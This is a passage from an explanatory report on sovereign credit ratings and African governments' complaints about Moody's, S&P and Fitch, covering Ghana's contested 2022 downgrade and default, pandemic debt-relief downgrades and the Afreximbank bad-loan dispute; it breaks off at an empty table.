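# Sovereign credit ratings and African states' complaints of dependence on foreign raters

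## How sovereign ratings work and why African governments depend on three firms

A sovereign credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a government is to repay its debts in full and on time. Governments that borrow from investors abroad usually need at least one, since few of those investors can study the public finances of Benin or Kenya themselves. Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch Ratings, known as the Big Three, supply nearly all the ratings that matter. Their opinions influence more than 95 per cent of the world's rated debt, according to *Sovereign Credit Ratings* (2025), a United Nations Development Programme study that former sovereign rating analysts helped to write. All three firms began in the United States as publishers of bond information. Moody's started in 1909 with manuals on railway companies.

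Most rated African governments have poor ratings. The African Union and many national leaders argue that the agencies judge the continent too harshly, or at least from too far away. The continent's own agency, the Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA), launched in Mauritius on 7 October 2026.

### The scale

S&P and Fitch write their ratings in letters, from AAA at the top to D for default, with a plus or minus for the steps in between. Moody's uses its own letters and adds the numbers 1 to 3. Each step is called a notch, and modern scales have about 22. The top ten notches, down to BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), are investment grade. Everything below is speculative grade, which traders call junk.

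The table compares the two notations. The examples come from UNDP's list of recent African downgrades, so some of these governments' ratings have changed since.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Grade | An African government that fell to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to A- | Aaa to A3 | Investment | None on the list |
| BBB+ to BBB- | Baa1 to Baa3 | Investment | Mauritius, Baa3 at Moody's, July 2022 |
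| BB+ to BB- | Ba1 to Ba3 | Speculative | Namibia, BB- at Fitch, June 2022 |
| B+ to B- | B1 to B3 | Speculative | Uganda, B3 at Moody's, May 2024 |
| CCC+ to CCC- | Caa1 to Caa3 | Speculative | Ethiopia, Caa3 at Moody's, September 2023 |
| CC and C | Ca and C | Speculative | Ghana, C at Fitch, December 2022 |

An agency usually attaches an outlook (positive, stable or negative) to show which way it expects the rating to move. It also rates most governments twice, once for debt in their own currency and once for debt in foreign currency. A state can tax its citizens and print its own money, but it has to buy dollars, which may be scarce or ruinously expensive when a payment falls due. The foreign-currency rating reflects that risk, so it is often the lower of the two.

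The firms also differ slightly in what they measure. S&P and Fitch mainly estimate the chance of default, while Moody's focuses on expected loss, which combines that chance with how much investors would lose in a default.

### How an agency makes a rating

Analysts begin a rating with a scorecard. Fitch groups its indicators under the economy, public finances, the structure of the country and external finances. Moody's has a heading for "event risk", which covers domestic politics, geopolitics and the state of the banks. S&P asks for more data than Fitch and gives monetary policy its own heading. All three firms consider income per head, public debt, the effectiveness of government, the country's repayment record and its dependence on a few exports. A poor country that depends on copper exports and has defaulted before therefore starts with low marks, whoever the analyst is.

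Analysts take most of their figures from standard international series, such as those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and use national sources for more specialised data, such as debts the state has guaranteed for others. If a country's data fall below a minimum standard, the agency may refuse to rate it or withdraw an existing rating. Otherwise, analysts fill gaps with models and estimates, and UNDP acknowledges that the gaps leave room for subjective opinion. This matters more in Africa than in Europe because many African statistical offices publish late or incompletely.

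A lead analyst leads the work on each rating. A back-up analyst, often more senior, tests the reasoning, and junior staff gather data, sometimes from cheaper offices in countries such as India. At least two analysts normally meet government officials. They also talk to opposition politicians, companies and journalists, partly to check what the officials told them. S&P typically holds these meetings once a year, while Moody's analysts schedule them as they see fit.

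Analysts then rely more on judgement. Because the methods are forward-looking, analysts must forecast growth, deficits and debt, guess whether a new government will keep its predecessor's policies, and choose which other countries to compare the country with. The scorecard result informs the final letter rating but does not determine it.

The lead analyst sends a recommendation to a rating committee, normally of five to seven people, though three are enough in an emergency. A senior analyst chairs the meeting. Each eligible member has one vote and the majority decides. The agency keeps the members' names and the vote count secret, even from the government being rated.

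After the vote, the lead analyst tells the government the outcome and shows it the draft announcement. Officials often have only a few hours to reply before the agency publishes it. They can correct factual errors and ask the agency to remove confidential information, but they cannot reopen the decision. The deadline is short because a rating change moves bond prices, and the longer it stays private, the greater the risk that somebody trades on it.

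A government that wants a different result has to work for it early, while forecasts can still change. Botswana's Finance Ministry, for example, has hired a ratings adviser ahead of the March and April reviews by S&P and Moody's (Mguni and Timothy, 2026, *Govt doubles efforts to avoid credit rating downgrade*).

### Who pays

Under the usual issuer-pays model, a government asks an agency for a rating and pays a fee for it. An agency may also publish a rating that nobody requested, without charging a fee, and these unsolicited ratings have tended to be lower. One explanation is that analysts have less information and therefore rate cautiously. Critics suspect the agencies of punishing governments that don't buy ratings. Unsolicited ratings would be lower in either case, so the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

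Critics of the issuer-pays model usually worry that rating firms will be too generous to the borrowers who pay them, whereas African governments complain that the firms are too harsh. Borrowers can leave a firm. Ncube (2026) reported in *Morocco Phosphate Giant Cuts Ties With Fitch* that OCP, the Moroccan phosphate group, quit Fitch's review, and Fitch withdrew its ratings on 12 November 2026. S&P and Moody's still rate the company as investment grade. A borrower can therefore drop one of the three firms, but it can hardly drop all three and keep selling Eurobonds, the bonds that governments and companies sell abroad in a foreign currency, usually dollars or euros.

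### How a letter changes the price of debt

Investors price a government's bonds by the spread, the extra interest they demand above a benchmark such as US government bonds. A rating affects the spread partly by giving investors information and partly through rules that refer to ratings.

Many pension funds and other large investors have mandates that forbid or limit speculative-grade debt. When a government's rating falls below BBB-, some of its lenders may no longer buy its debt, whatever they think of the country. Regulators also use ratings. In 1975 US regulators began including designated agencies' ratings in their rules on how much capital securities dealers must hold. Any firm may sell ratings in the United States, but only those of designated agencies count under these rules. Similarly, an agency licensed in the European Union needs further approval before banks can use its ratings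 to calculate how much capital they need.

UNDP sets out two theories of why ratings have power. The first is that investors trust the agencies because of their reputation. The second is that regulators have given the agencies a licence, so their ratings would carry weight even if they predicted default badly. The difference matters to new competitors, because accurate ratings can earn an agency a reputation but are not enough to get it included in a pension fund's mandate.

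Laura Jaramillo and Catalina Tejada, economists at the IMF, measured how rating upgrades affected sovereign spreads in 35 emerging economies between 1997 and 2010. Daniel Cash, a scholar of rating agencies, summarises their results in allAfrica's *Africa's New Credit Agency* (2026). Reaching investment grade lowered spreads by 36 per cent, beyond what the country's economic figures would predict. An upgrade within investment grade lowered them by 5 to 10 per cent, while one within speculative grade had no measurable effect.

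If a government just below investment grade pays 3 percentage points more than the US on its bonds, a 36 per cent cut in that spread would bring it to 1.92 points and save $10.8 million a year on a $1 billion bond. On the same estimates, a government that rises from B to B+ would make no detectable saving. Most rated African governments are in speculative grade, many well below the line, so the results imply that a one-notch error adds little to their interest costs unless they are rated BB+, where it adds a great deal.

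I would not lean on the 36 per cent too hard.

The period ends in 2010, and Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advises governments, notes in *Rating African Sovereigns* that no sub-Saharan government except South Africa had sold debt on private international markets before 2006. A country that has just reached investment grade may also have improved in ways the economic figures don't show, such as becoming more predictable, which may explain some of the gain.

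Ratings do not fully explain the interest African governments pay. Between 2014 and 2021, sub-Saharan governments paid coupons (the fixed interest on a bond) that were on average 1.3 percentage points higher than those paid by governments in other emerging and developing economies. IMF researchers examined nearly 1,600 bonds from 89 countries, issued between 2003 and 2011, and found that sub-Saharan governments paid significantly more even when their ratings matched those of other borrowers. If this is right, better ratings would close only part of the gap.

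A low sovereign rating also hurts a country's companies and banks, because the government's rating effectively caps their international ratings. A sound bank in a B-rated country therefore struggles to borrow at a rating above B.

### How ratings came to Africa

South Africa received the continent's first sovereign rating in 1994. Ten African countries had one by 2002 and 22 by 2006, according to the African Peer Review Mechanism's *An Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA)*. The Mechanism, an African Union body, has led the Union's work on ratings since 2017.

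The US government and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) sponsored the jump in ratings, according to a 2024 Reuters investigation reprinted in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen as *How Africa's 'ticket' to prosperity fuelled a debt bomb*. The US government paid Fitch for the first evaluations, and UNDP paid S&P. When the sponsorship began, creditors were cancelling more than $100 billion of debt for nearly 40 poor countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and officials wanted a new source of money for development. Zephirin Diabre, who worked on the plan at UNDP, told Reuters that the World Bank could not provide it all in cheap loans. At a 2002 conference in Washington, US secretary of state Colin Powell called a sovereign rating "your country's ticket to the benefits of the global economy".

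Ghana was among the earliest. S&P gave it B+ in 2003, four notches below investment grade, and in 2007 the country sold its first Eurobond, $750 million at 8.5 per cent. Investors offered to buy four times that amount. Nigeria followed in 2011, Kenya and Ethiopia in 2014, and Angola and Cameroon in 2015. Interest rates in rich countries were very low after the financial crisis, so fund managers looked for investments that paid more. Bonds rose from about 6 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's external public debt in 2000 to more than 32 per cent in 2019. Over two decades, more than a dozen governments in the region borrowed nearly $200 billion this way.

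Some governments spent the money well. Rwanda used the $400 million it raised in 2013 to finish a convention centre and a hydropower plant. Others were left with half-built projects and dollar debts that cost more to repay whenever their currencies fell. Average public debt in the region rose from 30 per cent of GDP at the end of 2013 to nearly 60 per cent in 2022. David Beers, who ran S&P's sovereign ratings when the programme began, told Reuters he had never doubted there would be defaults.

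Moody's came late to rating African governments. Weyinmi Omamuli, a Nigerian economist the firm hired in 2010, said in a discrimination claim that a colleague had told her Moody's laughed the original proposal "out of the door". The colleague called this "pure myth", and the parties settled the case in 2015. Her contested account bears more on the firm's attitude than on any particular rating.

Reuters found no evidence of systemic bias in the ratings themselves. Ten researchers who had built models to imitate the agencies' methods said their models broadly agreed with the agencies on sub-Saharan countries. Neither they nor 20 others, some of them critics of the agencies, could name a study that found bias using a method like the agencies' own. Officials in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal also gave Reuters no evidence of bias when asked. This is decent evidence that the agencies apply their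 rules evenly, but not that the rules are good, because models that copy the agencies' criteria also copy the faults in those criteria.

The African Peer Review Mechanism counts 32 African countries with a rating from at least one of the three firms and 22 without, or 23 if all 55 African Union members are included. UNDP counts 34 rated countries in 2024.

### Which African governments are investment grade

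The African Peer Review Mechanism reports that eight African countries began with investment-grade ratings and only Botswana and Mauritius kept theirs. Morocco has since regained investment grade from S&P, which raised it to BBB- in September 2025. In November 2026, S&P kept the Moroccan company OCP at BBB- (Faouzi, 2026, *S&P Keeps OCP at Investment Grade Despite Sulfur Shock*). This is consistent with a sovereign rating at the same level, because a government's rating generally caps those of its companies. Fitch affirmed Morocco at BB+, one notch lower and below investment grade, in September 2026 (The North Africa Post, *Fitch affirms Morocco's BB+ rating with stable outlook*).

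That makes three governments with an investment-grade rating from at least one of the firms. S&P rates South Africa investment grade only in local currency. In November 2026 it raised the country's local-currency rating to BBB- and its foreign-currency rating to BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Xinhua's *South Africa welcomes S&P sovereign credit rating upgrade* (2026).

Mauritius and Botswana are only just above the investment-grade threshold. Moody's rates Mauritius Baa3, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a negative outlook (Ncube, 2026, *Mauritius Faces Moody's Deficit Test*). S&P gives Botswana the equivalent rating, also with a negative outlook (Sunday Standard, 2026, *S&P keeps Botswana investment grade, but…*). Moody's rates Botswana one notch higher, at Baa2, after cutting its rating on 25 September 2026 because of falling diamond revenue. This was its second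 cut to Botswana's rating in less than a year (IDEX Online, *Moody's Downgrades Botswana Again as Diamond Slump Persists*).

### Three different complaints

African criticism of the agencies mixes together claims that need different evidence and different remedies.

One claim is that the ratings are too low for the true risk. In principle, researchers can test this by comparing ratings with defaults, or African countries with similar countries elsewhere. Jan Friederich, who heads Fitch's sovereign ratings for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, answers that the ratings reflect how unusual the countries are. In 2023 government debt in sub-Saharan Africa stood at about 340 per cent of revenue, the highest of any region. If the claim is right, more accurate ratings would solve the problem, whether they came from a firm in New York or one in Port Louis.

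Another complaint is that the agencies' rules and methods suit African economies badly. The African Peer Review Mechanism lists complaints that the agencies downgrade quickly and upgrade slowly, consult too little and favour austerity. Nearly all their analysts work outside Africa. Fitch had no office on the continent when Reuters investigated, and the other two listed offices only in South Africa, whereas the European Union requires agencies that assess its countries to have a presence in the bloc. Friederich replies that an office in every country isn't feasible and that flying between African countries is not always easier than flying in from abroad. The methods could suit African economies badly even if the average rating were about right, since a poor method can be too harsh on one country and too generous to another.

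Raymond Gilpin, UNDP's chief economist for Africa, told Reuters that the agencies' small presence in Africa was "unconscionable", but that he saw no bias in how they apply their methods. Official statements seldom separate these two criticisms. *Credit Rating Agencies in an African Context*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), gives both less bias and a better reflection of African economies as the African Union's reasons for wanting its own agency.

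The remaining complaint is that dependence is wrong in itself. Governments feel bound to follow policies the agencies favour, and the African Peer Review Mechanism objects that African countries have no control over the firms that exert this pressure. Its chief executive, Marie-Antoinette Rose-Quatre, said Africa was "no longer content to be a passive observer", as quoted by Peter Fabricius in allAfrica's *Can an African Credit Rating Agency Overcome Investor Scepticism?* (2026). No statistical test could answer this complaint, because a government might accept that every rating it ever received was accurate and still object that it had no part in making the rules and no alternative to the agencies.

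Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for relying on another party's judgement because one cannot make or check it oneself, as a patient relies on a doctor. Bond investors depend on rating agencies in this way because they cannot audit a country such as Ghana themselves. The Ghanaian government knows its own accounts better than any visiting analyst, but it cannot see how the rating committee voted or why. It depends on the agencies because lenders rely on their ratings and not on the government's own opinion of its creditworthiness.

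An African agency can therefore relieve governments of this dependence only if investors come to rely on it too. Fabricius raises a doubt they are likely to have, asking whether the agency would amount to Africa "marking its own homework".

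## Ghana in 2022: a contested downgrade followed by default

Ghana's dispute with Moody's began in February 2022, when the finance ministry argued that the country's new rating was too low and that Moody's had assigned it from abroad. In December the government stopped paying most of its foreign creditors, so both arguments can be checked against the default.

### How Ghana lost the bond market

Ghana's public debt rose from 57 per cent of GDP in 2017 to about 80 per cent at the end of 2021. In *Ghana*, Grigorian and Vessereau (2024) blame this on a bank rescue that cost about 7 per cent of GDP, extra spending tied to the president's 2020 re-election campaign, and the pandemic. Interest was the harder problem, as Fitch expected it to take almost 47 per cent of government revenue in 2022, against a median of 11 per cent for governments rated B, according to a commentary in *Ghana's Financing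 Challenges Set to Rise if Yields Remain High* (African Eye Report).

Ghana sold $3 billion of Eurobonds in spring 2021, but in October it abandoned a plan to sell $1 billion more. By 1 November, insurance against a Ghanaian default cost 10.3 percentage points a year more than insurance on US government debt, more than double its average over the previous year. Of the 64 countries with such insurance, only Argentina, El Salvador and Sri Lanka cost more to insure (RANE's *The Greater Risks of Ghana's Growing Debt Vulnerability* (2021)). Later that month the government failed to get its e-levy through a divided parliament. It was counting on this 1.75 per cent tax on electronic payments to shrink the deficit.

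Investors sold Ghana's bonds, which lowered prices and raised yields, the return a buyer earns at the market price. The yield on a Eurobond due in 2027 rose from 5.5 per cent at the start of 2021 to 11.3 per cent at the end of the year, according to the United Nations' *Ghana and the Credit Rating Agencies*. Foreign reserves looked healthier. The central bank counted $9.7 billion, enough for a little over four months of imports.

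Fitch cut Ghana from B to B- on 14 January 2022, citing the country's loss of market access. Two days later the finance ministry said the yields on Ghana's Eurobonds were unwarranted and that "Ghana's fundamentals remain strong" (Bloomberg, *Ghana Says Eurobond Yields Don't Reflect Economic Reality*, 2022).

### The cut, the protest and the default

Moody's analysts spoke to Ghanaian officials by video between 28 January and 3 February. On 4 February the firm lowered Ghana from B3 to Caa1 and changed the outlook from negative to stable. S&P kept Ghana at B-, its equivalent of B3, on the same day. The two ratings were one notch apart, but Moody's downgrade moved Ghana from the B band to the Caa band, which is for governments at high risk of default.

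On 6 February, Ghana's Ministry of Finance published its protest, *Moody's Downgrades Ghana's Rating to CAA1 and Stabilizes the Outlook* (2022). The ministry complained of "an institutionalized bias against African economies" and said that Moody's had already rejected its formal appeal. Two days later the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) backed Ghana. Citi Business News reported that the APRM urged Moody's to review the appeal and send analysts to the country. The APRM also urged Ghana to regulate the foreign agencies, which need no licence to rate it.

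The government got its e-levy in 2022, but the tax raised far less than planned. Ghana sold no Eurobonds that year and raised little new commercial financing abroad apart from a $750 million loan from the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank). It relied on local lenders and then on the central bank, whose overdraft to the government reached 7.2 per cent of GDP. On 5 December the government asked domestic bondholders to swap their bonds for new ones that paid no interest in 2023. On 19 December it suspended payments on its Eurobonds, its commercial loans and most of its debts to other governments. It kept paying the World Bank and other multilateral lenders.

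The figures below come from the IMF's *Request for an Arrangement Under the Extended Credit Facility* (2023) and the *2022 Annual Public Debt Report* from Ghana's Ministry of Finance.

| | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Public debt as a share of GDP (IMF) | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Foreign reserves, central bank's count | $9.7 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Foreign reserves without oil funds and pledged assets (IMF) | $5.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
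| Yield on the Eurobond due in 2026 | 10.6% | 47.1% |
| Interest on three-month Treasury bills | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Inflation | 12.6% | 54.1% |

Ghana's debt-to-GDP ratio swung with the exchange rate. In November, when a dollar cost about 13 cedis, the Ministry of Finance's *Monthly Public Debt Newsletter* (2022) gave a provisional figure of 94 per cent. By the end of December the official exchange rate was back below 9 cedis to the dollar.

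### The charges against Moody's

Moody's had not replied publicly when African Business ran *Ghana slams 'leviathan' ratings agencies after Moody's downgrade* (2022), so the agency's side of the argument has to come from its rating announcement, which the Ghanaian radio station Kasapa FM published at length.

The ministry said that Moody's had left out the spending controls and early deficit cuts in the 2022 budget, but Moody's had covered at least the main measures. It discussed the November budget and the promised 20 per cent cut in non-interest spending. It calculated that this cut would leave spending only 4 per cent below the previous year's in cash terms, or 16 per cent after inflation, and doubted that the government could manage even that.

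The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the plan was credible, and on that point Moody's was right. The IMF later found that the government could not enforce the cuts because ministries had committed money beyond their budgets. The deficit came to 11 per cent of GDP, against a budgeted 7 per cent.

The ministry also alleged "inaccurate balance of payment statistics" but did not say which figures were wrong. If the reserve figure in the announcement was wrong, the error favoured Ghana. Moody's put reserves at $9.3 billion in October 2021 and called that eight months of imports. In January the ministry had claimed only "more than five months", and its later debt report gives 4.3 months for the end of 2021.

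The complaint about the analyst has more merit. She had taken over coverage of Ghana at the start of January, about four weeks before the decision, and had not visited in that role. According to the ministry, the rating committee refused to wait until she knew the country better. APRM added that relying on one primary analyst for West Africa's second-largest economy made bias more likely. That argument is weaker, because a lead analyst has to persuade a committee, and the ministry itself named a colleague who supervised her. Fitch, with different analysts, had cut Ghana's rating three weeks earlier for much the same reasons.

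Ghana's strongest objection was to the cut in its governance score. The ministry said Moody's had offered no figures to justify it. Moody's cited weak tax collection and unaffordable debt, but both already counted against Ghana under public finances, so Moody's may have marked the country down twice for the same weakness.

The remaining issue is the desk review. No one has pointed to a visit to Ghana by Moody's, and a week of video calls is a weak basis for a decision of this size. How much this matters depends on what analysts would have learned in Accra.

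### What a nearer analyst would have learned

Misheck Mutize, APRM's lead expert on credit ratings, argues in *Rating agencies and Africa* (2024) that the agencies work too far from the African countries they rate. Mutize counts five to ten analysts in total at the South African offices of S&P and Moody's, covering about 25 governments, companies and local authorities. Fitch closed its African office in 2015. Analysts based abroad spend at most two weeks a year in a country they rate.

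The workload figures are less damning than they look. They come to between two and a half and five issuers per analyst, or twice that if every issuer also needs a back-up analyst, and Mutize gives no comparable figure for analysts covering Europe or Asia. The two weeks matter more, because analysts have wide discretion in scoring qualitative factors such as the strength of institutions, which S&P, for example, scores from 1 to 6. An analyst who barely knows a country has little basis for a score and, in Mutize's account, falls back on pessimistic assumptions.

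Alexandra Mousavizadeh, a former Moody's analyst, makes a related criticism in the African Sovereign Debt Justice Network's *Fifty First Sovereign Debt News Update* (2022). She calls the approach "one size fits all" and says analysts should give more weight to what a government borrows for. In Ghana's case, though, analysts who did so would have found the bank rescue and the election spending.

Mutize also cites research on European finance ministers, which found that a minister's connection to a senior person at a rating agency could raise the country's rating by 0.5 to 1.3 notches. The higher rating is not necessarily more accurate, because the person at the agency may simply be more lenient toward a friend.

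Some of what an analyst could have learned in Accra would have helped Ghana. APRM's *Technical Support Mission on International Credit Ratings* (2024), based on a visit in March 2024, describes a badly organised ministry. The three officials who dealt with the agencies had no terms of reference and treated the agencies' requests as secondary to their other work. Debt reports were out of date or missing from the ministry's website. APRM suspects that some decisions went against Ghana because analysts mistook poor preparation for a refusal to cooperate. An analyst living in Accra could have got round much of this by visiting the ministry. They might also have noticed how strongly the economy was recovering, since it grew 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2021, but Moody's was already forecasting growth of around 5 per cent a year.

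Other local knowledge would have counted against Ghana's rating. By the end of 2021, according to the IMF, the government owed suppliers and power producers 5.3 per cent of GDP in unpaid bills. Many contractors in Accra must have known they were not being paid. The central bank's $9.7 billion of reserves included oil funds and assets it had already pledged, and without those it had $5.2 billion. In its announcement, Moody's relied on the broader measure of reserves, called it a buffer, and did not mention the unpaid bills. A better-informed analyst would probably have had more reason to downgrade Ghana than Moody's gave.

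One of Mutize's own examples supports this. Cameroon paid some of its foreign debts late in 2022, and he faults the agencies for lacking timely official information about it. With better contacts, they would presumably have learned of the late payments sooner.

### Did the downgrade cause the default?

Moody's moved Ghana into a band for governments at high risk of default, and Ghana defaulted within eleven months. The outcome supported that downgrade over S&P's decision to leave its rating unchanged. But a single default is weak evidence, because many governments rated Caa1 keep paying, and a proper test needs default rates across all rated countries. If Moody's erred, it was probably by being too lenient, since it gave Ghana a stable outlook and thought that modest foreign repayments in 2022 and 2023 would give the government more time.

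APRM replies that the agencies helped cause the default. A government that relies on new bonds to repay old ones needs willing buyers. If a downgrade scares them off, it must borrow at home at higher rates or have the central bank create the money. Inflation then rises and the currency falls, which makes dollar debts harder to pay. Eventually the government defaults, and the rating appears to have predicted it. Ghana went through nearly all of these steps in 2022.

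The rating actions could have caused Ghana's loss of market access only if they came first, and mostly they didn't. APRM says that Fitch's commentary on a possible loss of access brought it about, but Fitch published that commentary on 1 November 2021, after the government had dropped its bond sale in October and the cost of insuring its debt had doubled. APRM also objects that Ghana had enough cash for its near-term payments, but Fitch said so in its opening lines. In the same report, APRM says that parliament's opposition to the e-levy set off the panic among bondholders.

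The average spread on Ghana's dollar bonds rose from 6.83 percentage points in September 2021 to 11.45 points in the second week of January, days before Fitch's downgrade and more than three weeks before Moody's (NorvanReports' *Ghana debt moves deeper into distress as investors lose patience*). On the first trading day after Moody's acted, Ghana's 2051 bond fell by as much as 1.8 cents on the dollar, to 71.7 cents (RegTech Africa's *Ghana*). The bond pays 8.95% a year, so the fall added roughly 0.3 percentage points to its yield. The Center for Global Development's *Ghana Rages Against the Rating Agencies* (2022) puts the drop in some bonds at 3.4 cents and argues that it probably shut Ghana out of the markets. Yet one Ghanaian bond had already lost 10 cents in the first days of January.

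Timing alone can't settle the matter, because investors try to sell before a downgrade. Fitch had put Ghana on a negative outlook in June 2021, and Moody's also had it on a negative outlook before downgrading it, so fear of the agencies may explain part of the autumn sell-off. But high borrowing costs also kept Kenya from issuing Eurobonds in the first half of 2022, according to the ministry's debt report, and Kenya isn't among the five African countries that APRM lists as downgraded in those months. Global conditions could therefore close the market to an African government without a new downgrade. Ghana also had its own problems well before Moody's acted, since by January its spread was 4.75 points above the African average.

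The later rise in Ghana's yields is weak evidence about Moody's downgrade, because Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, twenty days after it, and US interest rates were soon climbing. By the second quarter, hardly any African government could sell a Eurobond.

APRM's argument cannot be ruled out, because some investors were buying Ghana's bonds again early in 2022 (BNN Bloomberg's *Investors See Value in Ghana's Beaten-Down Bonds*), and Nigeria, South Africa and Angola all sold Eurobonds in the first half of the year. Without the downgrade, Ghana might have sold some too, although borrowing at yields above 11 per cent would have added to interest payments that already took half of its revenue.

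The other possibility concerns foreign holders of Ghana's local-currency bonds. Their holdings fell from $4.8 billion to $1.7 billion during 2022, according to figures compiled by Grigorian and Vessereau. The weaker cedi explains about $1.5 billion of that fall, and investors sold or did not renew the remaining amount, roughly $1.7 billion. These exits would have drained reserves and pushed the cedi down, as Fitch had warned in November. Weekly records of the holdings before and after 4 February would show whether the downgrade drove investors out or they were already leaving.

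## Who decides what counts as default: debt relief in 2020 and the Afreximbank dispute

No one doubts that Ghana defaulted in December 2022, because it announced that it had stopped paying its bondholders. Default is harder to judge when a government pauses payments with its lenders' consent, or falls months behind on a loan that the lender still expects to recover in full. Each rating agency writes its own rules for such cases. African governments have disputed those rules twice, first over the debt relief that the G20 offered during the pandemic and then over loans made by the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank), a trade bank in Cairo that African states founded by treaty in 1993.

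### Why the agencies treat a pause and a restructuring differently

In April 2020 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, offered 73 of the poorest countries a pause in repaying loans from other governments. The pause, called the Debt Service Suspension Initiative (DSSI), ran from May 2020 to the end of 2021. Countries still owed the postponed payments, with interest, so the lending governments were meant to lose nothing. The G20 invited private lenders to offer the same terms, but almost none did.

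A pause was little use to countries that owed more than they could repay. The G20 and the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, agreed the Common Framework for these countries in November 2020. A debtor using the framework renegotiates with all its government lenders together, then must ask its private lenders for relief at least as generous, a rule known as comparability of treatment.

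Under the agencies' definitions, a government defaults if it misses a payment to private lenders, or if it persuades them to accept less than it promised because they might otherwise get nothing. Falling behind on a loan from another government doesn't count.

Suppose a government has $500 million for debt payments this year but owes $300 million to other governments and $300 million to bondholders, leaving it $100 million short. If the other governments agree to wait, it can pay its bondholders in full, so the pause makes a default on the bonds less likely. If it enters the Common Framework instead, it has to ask the bondholders for relief too, and the agencies will call that a default.

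The rule makes sense for the people who use ratings, because they mostly buy bonds and don't lend on behalf of governments. It also means a government could be years behind on its debts to China and keep its rating, as long as it paid its bondholders.

### The four downgrades the African Union cites

The African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) says the rating agencies downgraded Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Senegal "precisely because of their participation" in debt relief. Kane (2026), in *The ALSF unpacking sovereign finance*, makes the same claim about Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, and ties Ethiopia's downgrades to the Common Framework.

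The Ethiopian example is well supported. The government said at the end of January 2021 that it would use the Common Framework. In February (Kane says the spring), Fitch cut its rating from B to CCC and S&P cut it from B to B-, because private creditors might have to take losses. Both agencies applied the same rule to the same announcement, but Fitch moved Ethiopia into the band for governments at high risk of default while S&P left it in the B band. Ethiopia missed a payment on its only Eurobond in December 2023, nearly three years after the downgrades.

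The other three cases are weaker. Moody's put the ratings of Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal under review for downgrade in mid-2020 because it thought joining the DSSI might lead to losses for private lenders, but it confirmed all three ratings later that summer. S&P did cut Cameroon's rating in April 2020, but that was before the suspension began.

"Downgraded" is therefore the wrong word for at least Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal. Still, the complaint against Moody's has some merit. A review publicly warns investors, and Moody's issued that warning over a scheme that private lenders were free to refuse, as nearly all of them did.

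The agencies' general defence, according to the African Sovereign Debt Justice Network, is that they follow their own rules and that a government that needs a moratorium has shown its credit is weaker. They point to the defaults of Zambia and Mali. Zambia's default in 2020 is a fair example, but Mali's is a poor one because it missed payments in 2022 after its neighbours' sanctions cut it off from the regional payments system.

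### Did fear of a downgrade keep governments out?

APRM also says that most governments stayed out of both schemes because they feared a downgrade. That is wrong for the DSSI, since the World Bank lists 48 of the 73 eligible countries as participants, about 30 of them African.

UNDP has counted only four applicants, which fits the Common Framework but not the DSSI. Raji (2026) notes in *African development requires cheaper sustainable debt* that the Framework has been available since 2020 and that its users have been Chad, Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia. APRM's brief dates the Framework to November 2023, which must be a mistake, because two agencies had cut Ethiopia's rating over it in 2021.

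Fear of a downgrade plausibly kept some governments out of the Debt Service Suspension Initiative (DSSI). Benin, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda did not join, and Kenya held back until early 2021. All five had sold Eurobonds and wanted to protect their market access. The economist Carlos Lopes accused the agencies of "effectively threatening these countries with rating downgrades" if they accepted a moratorium, and a finance minister in Accra or Nairobi would have seen Moody's reviews in mid-2020 as a threat.

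But these governments had other reasons to hesitate. The DSSI limited new borrowing at market rates, which was awkward for any country planning a Eurobond. It also postponed only payments owed to other governments, so it saved little for countries whose debts were mostly to bondholders and the World Bank. Nobody has separated the effect of these motives from that of the fear of a downgrade.

Governments were right to expect a downgrade if they applied to the Common Framework, because they would be asking bondholders to take a loss. The process was also slow. Zambia's restructuring left its economy at a standstill for more than three and a half years, according to *Zambia* (2024), a Center for Global Development working paper. A government that saw this would have had good reason to delay applying even if it had no credit rating.

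### Ratings that fall when money is short

These complaints reflect a broader one, that ratings are procyclical. Agencies upgrade in good times and downgrade in bad ones, so borrowing becomes more expensive when a government most needs to borrow. A fall below investment grade is worse because it can force some funds to sell the government's bonds at once, which is known as the "cliff effect".

Kane reports that the agencies downgraded or attached a negative outlook to about 20 of 32 African countries during the pandemic, or 62 per cent, against 45 per cent in Asia and 28 per cent in the Americas, even though sub-Saharan economies shrank only mildly. The 62 per cent seems to include countries that received only a negative outlook, so it would overstate the share that were downgraded. Even a mild recession can also badly damage a government that already spends much of its revenue on interest.

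Kenya is APRM's more recent example. Moody's cut the country's rating in July 2024, after protests over a tax bill, and S&P did not immediately follow. In January 2025 Moody's changed Kenya's outlook from negative straight to positive. APRM called this an admission that the earlier negative view had been premature and speculative. But Moody's left the rating itself at Caa1, so the change was at most an admission that it had been too pessimistic about where Kenya's credit was heading.

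Even accurate ratings will follow the economic cycle to some extent, because governments are more likely to default in a slump. Showing that ratings cause procyclical harm requires evidence that agencies cut them by more than the risk has risen, or that the cuts themselves bring default closer. The regional comparison doesn't settle whether agencies cut too far, and Ghana's experience in 2022 leaves open whether the cuts brought default closer.

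### One loan book, two bad-loan ratios

In the Afreximbank dispute, the same problem arises over individual loans. A bank's non-performing loan ratio is the share of its lending that has gone bad. Afreximbank reported a ratio of 2.33 per cent for 2024 and 2.44 per cent at the end of March 2025. On 4 June 2025 Fitch cut the bank from BBB to BBB-, the last step of investment grade, with a negative outlook. Fitch estimated the ratio at 7.1 per cent and called the bank's risk management weak, as Bizcommunity's *Fitch downgrades Afreximbank to one notch above 'junk'* (2025) reports. Fitch treats anything above 6 per cent as high risk.

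The gap comes from the bank's exposure to three governments. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported each one's share of the bank's total exposures, and Fitch's figure can be reproduced from those shares.

| Share of the bank's exposures | Afreximbank's count | Fitch's count |
|---|---|---|
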